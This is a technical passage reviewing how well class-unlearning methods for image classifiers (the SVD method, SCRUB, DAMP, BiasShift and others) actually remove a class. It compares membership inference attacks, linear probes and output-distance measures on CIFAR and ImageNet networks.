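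The SVD method scored between 95.5 and 100 in the main single-class tests. But the attack measures little more than forget accuracy does, because it uses only the model's confidence in "cat" for cat images. Blocking the "cat" output reduces that confidence to zero, so a model with that output blocked should score about as well as a retrained one.

The attack is also erratic. Forget accuracy was zero in every row of this table. The scores are averages over ten forget classes, with standard deviations where the paper gives them.

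| Method | Dataset and network | Attack score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NegGrad+ | CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 100 |
| SCRUB | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0 |
| SCRUB | ImageNet, VGG11 | 99.92 ± 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent | CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 29.98 ± 48.27 |
| SSD | CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 20 ± 42.16 |
| SSD | ImageNet, VGG11 | 60 ± 51.64 |
| SVD method | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 98.28 ± 5.43 |

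SSD's attack scores on ten ImageNet classes have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 51.64, exactly what six scores of 100 and four of 0 would give. By this measure, SSD probably succeeded completely for six classes and failed completely for four, although the network recognised no test images from any of the ten. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 edited with SCRUB scored 0, while the original network, which still recognised 95% of the images, scored 0.03. The edited network would therefore rank as slightly worse at forgetting than the original.

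One possible cause is the unequal size of the two groups. If the SVM's training set included all the retained CIFAR-10 images, it had 45,000 members and 9,000 non-members, so the SVM could reach 83% accuracy by labelling every image a member. Every forgotten image would then count as a member, and the score would be 0. A small change in the network's confidence might switch the SVM between this rule and a useful one.

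Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used the same attack on their own CIFAR-10 networks and got very different scores for some methods. With ResNet18, SCRUB scored 85.0 instead of 0, and gradient ascent scored 96.7 instead of 0, even though gradient ascent had not fully removed the class. The SVD method scored 97.2, close to the original 95.5. The SVD method's good score therefore seems repeatable, but the zeros that ranked SCRUB below it in the original comparison do not.

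### Comparing groups of models

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) classes the SVM test as a "population" attack, which applies one rule to every image and so ignores differences between images. Any network may give a blurred cat a low confidence, but only a network that has forgotten cats gives a clear one a low confidence. The paper describes the test's input as the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, whereas Kodge's paper describes it as a confidence score.

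Their stronger attack, U-LIRA, makes a separate rule for each image:

1. Train several networks on data that includes the image, then apply the unlearning method to each.
2. Train several more networks without the image.
3. Record the probability p that each network gives to the image's true label, rescaled as log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a normal distribution to each group of values.
5. Calculate the same value for the network under attack, and see which distribution makes it more likely.

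Suppose the values for one cat average −6 in the unlearned networks and −8 in the retrained ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the network under attack gives −6.5, this value is 2.7 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second, so the attack estimates a 73% probability that the network is an unlearned one. The two averages correspond to probabilities of 0.25% and 0.03% for "cat", so neither group would label the image a cat. If the two groups had identical distributions, the attack's accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

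Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set and ran unlearning 40 times on each, removing 200 random dog images each time. Before unlearning, U-LIRA and the best population attack were both more than 78% accurate. After the best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which suggests nearly perfect unlearning, but U-LIRA generally remained more accurate. These experiments show a weakness of population attacks, but they removed only part of a class, so they don't measure how well any method removes a whole one.

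### Two U-LIRA results for the SVD method

Kodge and colleagues also ran a smaller version of U-LIRA, with eight unlearned and eight retrained ResNet18 networks. They fitted the distributions to seven pairs of networks and used the eighth to set the detection threshold. According to the abstract, the SVD method outperformed the best baseline by 1.8%.

The caption of the results chart gives the dataset as CIFAR-10, but this is almost certainly a mistake for CIFAR-100, which is the dataset given in the abstract, the introduction and the description of the experiment. According to the description, the eight networks were trained on the entire CIFAR-100 training set, and the attack targeted the CIFAR-100 networks from the main results.

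A lead of 1.8% does not show how close the SVD method came to the ideal of 50%. The experiment also seems to have scored the attack only on unlearned networks. If so, a badly placed threshold could make the attack identify almost any percentage of them as unlearned, even if they were identical to retrained networks. Hayes and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of forgotten and unseen images.

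Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran U-LIRA on CIFAR-10 with three unlearned and three retrained ResNet18 networks. Their own method, TREW, fine-tunes the network to match an estimate of the retrained network's outputs. TREW-2R does the same but changes only two layers.

| Method | U-LIRA accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| TREW-2R | 67.72 |
| TREW | 71.12 |
| SCRUB | 71.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.57 |
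| SVD method | 79.30 |
| Gradient ascent | 84.47 |
| SalUn | 97.50 |

An earlier version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives the same figures for the SVD method and SalUn, and 68.0% for its own method. No method came close to 50%. The SVD method ranked fifth of the twelve tested, behind SCRUB and ordinary fine-tuning.

This result does not directly contradict Kodge's, because the datasets, baselines and attack settings differed. Both tests also used few networks, and seven values, or three, give only a rough estimate of the distribution for each image. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's description mentions "class-conditional statistics", which suggests that the attack used averages over a class instead of a separate rule for each image.

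Even a large U-LIRA experiment would miss part of the output, because the attack uses only the probability of the true label. For a cat image, two networks can give "cat" the same tiny probability but divide the rest very differently between dog, deer and truck. The attack can also distinguish a network that gives "cat" 0.25% from one that gives it 0.03%, a difference that may have no practical importance.

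### The nearest-class attack

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed an attack for class unlearning that uses the retain classes instead. The adversary receives a network and the name of a class and must decide whether the training data included that class.

To test for "automobile", the attack trains a simple classifier to separate test images of trucks from those of the other retained classes, using the "truck" score that a retrained network gives each image. It then runs this classifier on test images of automobiles and records the percentage with a truck-like score. It repeats this for every other retained class, and the class with the highest percentage is the nearest one. Finally, it repeats the measurement for that class on the unlearned network. The closer the result is to the retrained network's percentage, the better.

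The table gives these percentages. The first three rows are each for one forget class with ResNet18, and the last two are averages over all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Forgotten class and nearest class | Retraining | Fine-tuning | SVD method | SCRUB | SalUn | TREW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 8 and 3 | 74.6 | 58.7 | 49.6 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10, automobile and truck | 90.1 | 76.7 | 52.2 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 83.6 |
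| CIFAR-100, beaver and shrew | 74.9 | 56.8 | 39.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-10 average, ResNet18 | 95.3 | 84.8 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 average, VGG19 | 94.1 | 79.7 | 65.4 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 94.6 |

The SVD method came much closer to retraining than SCRUB and SalUn did, but still fell short by 25 to 38 points. For automobiles, the standard deviation was 1.0 points after retraining and 3.9 after the SVD edit, so an adversary who knew both averages could tell a retrained network from an edited one almost every time. SCRUB did well on U-LIRA but badly on this test, which shows that the two tests overlap little.

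The adversary does not need the original training data. In another experiment, the researchers split the CIFAR-10 training set in two and gave the adversary only the half that the original network was not trained on. They used a single retrained network for comparison. Automobiles had a truck-like score in 83.1% of cases after retraining and 47.9% after the SVD edit.

This attack should also detect output blocking, which would score well under the SVM attack. Training taught the original network to give cars a low truck score because the right answer was "automobile", and blocking the "automobile" output leaves that score unchanged. A retrained network never had to learn to tell cars from trucks.

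### How much a gap in this score means

TREW's own settings show how sensitive the score is. For each forgotten image, TREW starts from the original network's probabilities p(y), drops the forget class and rescales the rest to add up to 1, which gives p̃(y). It then shifts these probabilities towards similar classes:

q(y) ∝ p̃(y) · exp(β·s_y),

where s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten one and β sets the strength of the shift. The similarities come from the weights of the classifier's last layer. For "automobile", the cosine similarity is 0.937 with truck, 0.922 with ship and 0.919 with airplane.

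With β = 0, q is just the output with one class removed and the others rescaled. Fine-tuning towards it gave a nearest-class score of 47.2 for automobiles. The SVD method scored 52.2, so by this measure its edit was hardly better than rescaling.

With β = 10, the score rose to 82.1, although truck's share of the weights on the nine retain classes rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. A modest change in the target probabilities can therefore move the score by 35 points, so the SVD method's 38-point gap may correspond to a smaller difference in outputs than it seems to. With a stronger shift, β = 20, the score rose to 98.6, above the 90.1 for retraining, and retain accuracy fell to 77.7%.

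The SVD method did worse in the earlier version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, where its nearest-class score was 0.944, compared with 0.001 for retraining. But that version describes the attack's setup inconsistently, so it is unclear what the two numbers measure. The latest version defines the attack step by step, so its figures are a better guide. They place the SVD method between retraining and the worst methods. The attack and the fine-tuning method are called MIA-NN and TRW in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), and CMIA and TREW in the latest version.

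### Distance between whole distributions

Total variation distance compares all the probabilities at once. For two distributions p and q, it is

½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|,

the amount of probability that would have to move from some classes to others to turn p into q. In the opening example, dog would need another 0.2, taken equally from deer and frog, so the distance is 0.2. It is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no class.

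Wang and colleagues found that the SVD method's outputs differed from the retrained model's by a distance of 0.1883, compared with 0.0227 to 0.0898 for the other methods they tabulated. That is more than twice the distance of the next worst method. This measure has no threshold that could exaggerate a small difference, so it is stronger evidence of a mismatch than the earlier nearest-class scores. However, the latest version of the paper omits the comparison.

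A small distance also does not prove thorough unlearning. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately superficial method that retrains only the last layer to copy the original network's outputs with the forgotten class removed. They compared it with five gradient-based methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far each method's outputs were from a retrained network's. This divergence measures how much each of two distributions differs from their average, and it is zero only when they are the same.

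The superficial method came second, with a divergence of 0.519 against 0.469 for the best method. Its result on a membership inference attack was the closest to the retrained model's, and it took 6.2 seconds. It left all the features in the earlier layers unchanged, so these output tests could not detect that the network still contained them. The nearest-class attack would probably be better at detecting this method, because the method's target is the same rescaled distribution that TREW uses at β = 0.

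### Cats as dogs, cars as trucks

Kodge and colleagues present evidence that the SVD method sends forgotten images to the classes a retrained model would choose. After they removed "cat" from a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, the network labeled most cat images as other animals. Dog was the most common label, as it was after retraining. Wang and colleagues, however, concluded that the SVD method does not move automobiles to "truck" the way retraining does, and in the latest figures it still labels far fewer automobiles as "truck" than a retrained model does.

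The choice of class could explain part of this difference. The original VGG11 already confused many cats with dogs, so "dog" was often the next best label once the cat score had fallen. An original network may confuse automobiles with trucks less often, in which case the edit would cause fewer automobile images to be labeled "truck". The SVD method's nearest-class score also varied between classes, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points on ResNet18, and automobiles scored 15 points below the average.

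The architecture probably matters less. Kodge's team used VGG11 for the cats and the other group used ResNet18 for the automobiles, but the SVD method's average score was almost the same on ResNet18 and VGG19.

A more likely explanation is that the groups measured different things. Kodge's team counted which label scored highest for each image, whereas the nearest-class attack tests whether one score is as high as it usually is for real members of the class. In the two-dimensional example, the SVD edit gives the cat photo a dog score of 0.71 and a cat score of 0, so its label is "dog". But real dogs now have a dog score of 1.5. If images of other classes score about 0, a classifier might set its boundary halfway, at 0.75, and the cat photo would score just below it. The same photo would then support Kodge's conclusion if labels are counted and Wang's if the nearest-class attack is used.

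The same could happen in real networks, where the edit also weakens the forgotten images' activations. Kodge's team also compared the label counts by eye instead of calculating a distance, so they could have missed moderate differences from retraining.

The two groups may not have run the same procedure. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report running the SVD method for 10 epochs, but the method has no training epochs. This may be careless wording, or they may have added fine-tuning or used a different implementation. They also did not report their scaling coefficients, and a stronger or weaker edit could change which classes the model assigns to the forgotten images.

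An experiment to settle the question would remove "cat" and "automobile" separately from both VGG11 and ResNet18, using the published coefficient search. It would report the label counts, nearest-class score and total variation distance for each case, using the same test images and several retrained networks. The distance between pairs of retrained networks would show how much disagreement is normal. If automobiles were mostly labelled "truck" but still had low nearest-class scores, the difference in measurement would explain the conflict. If they received other labels while cats were still labelled "dog", the choice of class would matter more. The label counts for automobiles alone would answer much of the question, and they require only one edited and one retrained network.

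## What remains inside the network

Output suppression stops a network from predicting a class but can leave its hidden activations for images of that class unchanged. Feature removal changes those activations so that they no longer identify the class.

### Suppressing a label without changing a feature

A class's score is z_k = w_k·φ(x) + b_k, where φ(x) is the vector of activations entering the last layer, w_k is the weight vector for class k, and b_k is the class's bias. Subtracting a constant from the cat bias lowers the cat score by that amount for every photograph. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this edit BiasShift in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*. They removed one class from ResNet18 with shifts of 10 to 25, and forget accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets.

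| Dataset | Retain accuracy, retrained | Retain accuracy, BiasShift | Seconds, retraining | Seconds, BiasShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.67 | 96.14 | 1,972 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.18 | 76.56 | 2,088 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.36 | 65.26 | 15,776 | 0.027 |

Masking, which sets the class's score to minus infinity, blocks the output just as well as unlearning does. In Hatami and colleagues' tests, masking had a higher retain accuracy than DAMP in 19 of 24 comparisons. Kodge and colleagues also point out this trick, and conclude that existing evaluations may not be enough to guarantee privacy.

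Zheng's team suspect that many unlearning methods rely partly on the bias, because ordinary training lowers the bias of an absent class. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the bias b_k is p_k − 1 if k is the image's correct label and p_k otherwise, where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. Gradient descent moves the bias in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the cat bias rises on cat photographs and falls on all others, which means it only falls if the training data contains no cats.

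Retraining and SCRUB lower the forgotten class's bias only a little. Zheng and colleagues score a network as 1/(1 + gap), where the gap is the difference between the average biases of the forgotten and retained classes. For one CIFAR-10 class, their scores correspond to a gap of 0.03 in the original network, 0.16 after retraining, 0.64 after SCRUB and 15 after BiasShift. Lowering a class's bias by 0.64 cuts its odds by only about half. When Hatami and colleagues lowered the "frog" bias of a small network by 5.5, the network still recognised 19% of frogs. Changing the bias is therefore enough to pass the usual tests, as BiasShift does, but most of the forgetting in retraining and SCRUB must come from other weights.

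A normal bias doesn't show that features were removed either. The SVD method, MUpHT and DAMP all leave the biases unchanged, so each would get the same bias score as the original network. One method from Zheng's team trains only the last layer, which leaves all the earlier features in place, and its bias score on CIFAR-10 is 97.2, against 97.1 for the original.

### Edits confined to the last layer

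MUpHT by default edits only the last layer, so anyone who has the network and some labelled cat photographs can train a new last layer on the original network's features.

Gao and colleagues trained a new last layer for an unedited CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and the network recognised 94.0% of test images from the class that was to be forgotten, the same as with its original last layer. The result would be the same if MUpHT had first edited the original last layer, because the new layer would receive the same inputs. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average activation, which requires no new layer to be trained, also recognised 94.0%.

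The equivalent edit by Lee and colleagues projects the features and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. A new classifier trained on the projected features has less information to use, but someone with access to the network can take the original features from just before the projection.

Gao's team also applied the SVD method to the last layer alone. The table compares this with the full method for removing one class.

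| Dataset | Layers edited | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 92.02 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last only | 93.53 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 71.09 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last only | 73.47 | 2.60 |

Editing the other layers seems not worthwhile if accuracy is the only measure. It lowered retain accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100, and barely improved forgetting. Kodge's team, however, had found that forgetting in VGG11 weakened as they left more of the early layers unedited. The two results are compatible if Kodge's team kept the same scaling coefficients throughout and Gao's team chose stronger ones when editing only the last layer, though the difference in architecture could also matter.

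### How researchers test hidden layers

A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on a network's frozen activations. Its training data includes the forgotten class, and its accuracy on new images of that class shows how well a linear classifier can still identify them. A probe can use activations from any layer, but Gao's uses only the features that enter the network's own classifier.

Another approach compares how a network represents pairs of images. If two cat photographs produce similar activations while a cat and a ship produce different ones, the network still groups cats together. Researchers can calculate these similarities for many images and compare them with those in a retrained network.

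In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned network on the forgotten class again and count the epochs until its accuracy on that class recovers. Much faster recovery than in a retrained network suggests that the weights still hold information useful for recognizing the class. Gao and colleagues consider relearning time an unsuitable measure because performance on the forgotten class is easy to recover. The teams led by Kodge, Hatami and Gao do not report relearning times, so it is unclear how quickly a network edited by the SVD method or DAMP would recover.

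The right baseline for all these tests is the retrained network. Random guessing would recognise 10% of the images in a CIFAR-10 class, but a probe on Gao's retrained networks recognised 77.4% of a class that the networks had never seen. A probe accuracy of 70% after unlearning therefore does not by itself show that the unlearning failed.

### A direct test of the SVD method

Gao's team ran linear probes on networks edited by the SVD method, using ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of forgotten-class test images that the probes recognised after the method removed one class.

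| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 60.8 |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 85.2 | 46.4 |
| SVD method | 61.8 | 67.0 | 60.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 58.0 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.0 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 55.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the SVD method and SalUn both had a forget accuracy of zero, but the SVD method cut probe accuracy by 32 points, while SalUn hardly changed it. The SVD method's edits to the hidden layers therefore removed usable information, even though they seemed to have little effect on the output. The SVD method had the lowest probe accuracy of the seven unlearning methods tested on both CIFAR datasets. It was even lower than after retraining, so the edit went further than needed to match a network that had never seen the class.

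On Tiny ImageNet, however, the probe recognised almost as many images after the edit as before, even though forget accuracy at the output was only 2%. The scaling coefficients may have been strong enough to change the predicted labels but too weak for the hidden layers. This result is less certain than the CIFAR-10 result because it covers only five classes with 50 test images each, whereas the CIFAR-10 result covers all ten classes with 1,000 each.

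More information about the forgotten classes remained in the network when several classes were removed. With three CIFAR-10 classes removed, the probe recognised 83.6% of the forgotten images after the SVD edit and 67.3% after retraining. The SVD edit had already failed at the output, where forget accuracy was 57%.

In the table's CIFAR-100 results, the probe recognised the class more often in the retrained network (85.2%) than in the original (75.0%), even though only the original had trained on it. This is probably because networks fit their training images more closely than new ones. The probe learns from training images, so its boundaries for classes the network trained on are slightly wrong for test images. For a class the network has never seen, training and test images are equally new, so the probe works better on test images. Probe accuracy therefore depends on more than how much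 a network has learned about a class.

Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average gave similar results on the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, this method recognised 34.5% of the forgotten class's images after the SVD edit and 47.1% after retraining. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 64.8% and 70.4%.

### Why the SVD edit leaves something to find

In a real layer every importance weight is below 1, so multiplying an activation vector x by P_dis always makes it shorter. The edited vector, x − xP_dis, is therefore zero only if x is zero, and no two different activation vectors become the same after the edit. In principle, one could recover the original vector exactly.

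So the SVD method weakens features but doesn't delete them. In the two-dimensional example with weights of 0.99 and 0.75, the cat activation keeps a quarter of its second coordinate. A probe can compensate by multiplying that coordinate by four. In a real network, a faint signal is harder to use because it can be lost among the differences between individual images, and later layers may discard it. That is probably why probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94% to 62%.

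### Saliency maps and weight changes

Kodge's own evidence about the inside of the network comes mainly from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a class's score. The team made the maps with Grad-CAM, which adds up a convolutional layer's feature maps, weighting each by how strongly the class's score depends on it. After the team removed "cat" from a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, the map for "cat" no longer highlighted the animal's features, much as in a retrained network. In the paper's conclusion, the team writes that this analysis "confirms that no class-discriminatory features are retained after unlearning".

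Grad-CAM can't support such a strong conclusion, because the map depends on the cat score as well as on the features. Setting the last layer's cat weights to zero would make the map blank but leave every feature in place. But Grad-CAM would expose a pure bias shift, because that changes the score by a constant and leaves the map unchanged. Gao's probes still recognised 62% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, which also contradicts the general claim, at least for ResNet-18.

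Kodge and colleagues also take the larger weight changes in later layers as a sign that class-specific features are more prominent there. But the size of a weight change does not measure how much information about the class is left.

### DAMP's hidden layers

Hatami and colleagues designed DAMP to change hidden features, and tested whether it does. Their selectivity score compares two probes at each layer, one that separates forgotten from retained images and one that tells the retained classes apart:

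selectivity = (fall in forget-versus-retain separability) − (fall in retained-class accuracy).

Both falls are relative to the original network. Separability is the chance that the probe ranks a random forgotten image above a random retained one, so 50% is no better than guessing. If separability drops from 98% to 80% and retained-class accuracy from 90% to 87%, selectivity is 18 − 3 = 15 points. A negative score means that retained-class accuracy fell more than separability did.

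Masking and MUpHT with its default setting must score exactly zero in every hidden layer because neither changes those layers. The retrained network is still the reference, so a very high score isn't necessarily best.

The tests all used CNN-5 on CIFAR-10. They compared DAMP with retraining and seven other methods, including masking, SSD, SalUn and a form of gradient ascent, but did not include the SVD method.

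| Test | Class removed | What Hatami and colleagues report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selectivity | Cat and dog | DAMP is closer to retraining; the other methods score weakly, near zero or negatively |
| Similarity between images, stage 5 | Frog | DAMP's pattern is closer to retraining than the other methods' |
| Change in last-layer bias | Cat | DAMP has none; several other methods lower the "cat" bias |

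The bias result follows from DAMP's design, which never edits a bias. A more informative check applied a retrained network's bias changes to DAMP's network. Retain accuracy stayed at 92.4% and forget accuracy at zero, so DAMP's forgetting doesn't depend on the bias.

The similarity test is better evidence that DAMP changes deep features in the right direction. It measures how similar the network's activations for frog images are to those for deer, dogs, horses and ships, then subtracts the same similarities measured in a retrained network. But each test covers one choice of forgotten classes in one small network, and all the experiments used the same random seed. Without a second retrained network for comparison, it is hard to know how closely DAMP's similarities should match those of the first.

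Hatami's team also plotted the features with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and included trucks as a novel class. They argue that an unlearned network should treat forgotten and novel classes similarly, though not identically, because it may keep low-level features from the forgotten class. They treat the plots only as a qualitative check, since t-SNE distorts distances.

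### Similarity to the original network

A larger study suggests that unlearning methods often leave a network's features close to the originals. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 random ImageNet classes from ResNet-50 and compared features using centred kernel alignment. This measure calculates how similar each pair of images is within each network, then how well the two sets of similarities agree. It needs no labels or extra training.

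Every unlearned network was more similar to the original than to the retrained one. Gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn produced features that resembled neither, which suggests that they had damaged the network instead of removing the classes cleanly. Kim's team then repeated the unlearning, changing only the last layer. For many methods, this gave features and output scores close to those from unlearning the whole network, so most of the useful change had happened in the last layer.

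Some of the unlearned network's similarity to the original is expected because it starts from the original's weights, while a retrained network starts from random weights. Comparing the original with a second network trained from scratch on the same full dataset would show how much of the difference in similarity comes from the starting point alone.

The study included no closed-form edits. A last-layer MUpHT edit leaves the features unchanged, so its similarity to the original would be exactly 1. The SVD method and DAMP also start from the original's weights but change several layers, so their similarity has to be measured. Gao's results make it plausible that the SVD method would move further from the original than SalUn on CIFAR-10, but not on Tiny ImageNet.

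Kim and colleagues also propose a harder test, in which they remove the classes most similar to those in a later task. For example, they remove 100 ImageNet classes chosen for their relevance to a dataset of bird species, then check how well the remaining features distinguish those species. Leftover knowledge is difficult to detect when the removed classes are random, because other classes can supply similar features.

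### When suppression is enough

Suppression is enough if a product only has to avoid outputting a certain label. For example, a photo app can mask a discontinued category in a fraction of a second, with little or no loss of accuracy on other categories. Masking is also easy to undo. The SVD method and DAMP offer no advantage here and can harm neighbouring classes.

If the owner publishes the weights, anyone who inspects them can see which class was removed, because its bias is 15 lower than all the others. Deleting that class's row from the last layer avoids the outlier, but the features remain in the network.

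Suppression is also inadequate if someone will reuse the network for another task. They would usually discard the last layer and train a new one on the existing features. This would remove the whole MUpHT edit and leave the original network's features. Edits to earlier layers would remain, so the SVD method and DAMP suit this case better.

A legal duty to delete data is harder to translate into a test. Kodge and colleagues cite privacy law as a motive but do not derive a technical standard from it. If the aim is to undo the data's influence, the natural reference is a retrained model, whose probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 77%. That level would be acceptable because the same features arise without the deleted images, but MUpHT's 94% would be too high. The SVD method's 62% is below the reference, but this doesn't prove that every trace of the deleted images is gone. The probe only tests whether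 the class is recognisable, so an owner would also need to run membership inference attacks on those images.

Making a class unrecognisable even to someone who trains a new classifier requires a stricter standard than retraining. Gao and colleagues came closer to meeting it by tying each class's last-layer weights to the average of its features during unlearning, so that the classifier could not change while the features stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, their best version reduced probe accuracy to 31.2%, with a retain accuracy of 91.8%. The model's output still correctly classified 12.9% of the forgotten class, and the method needs gradient training.
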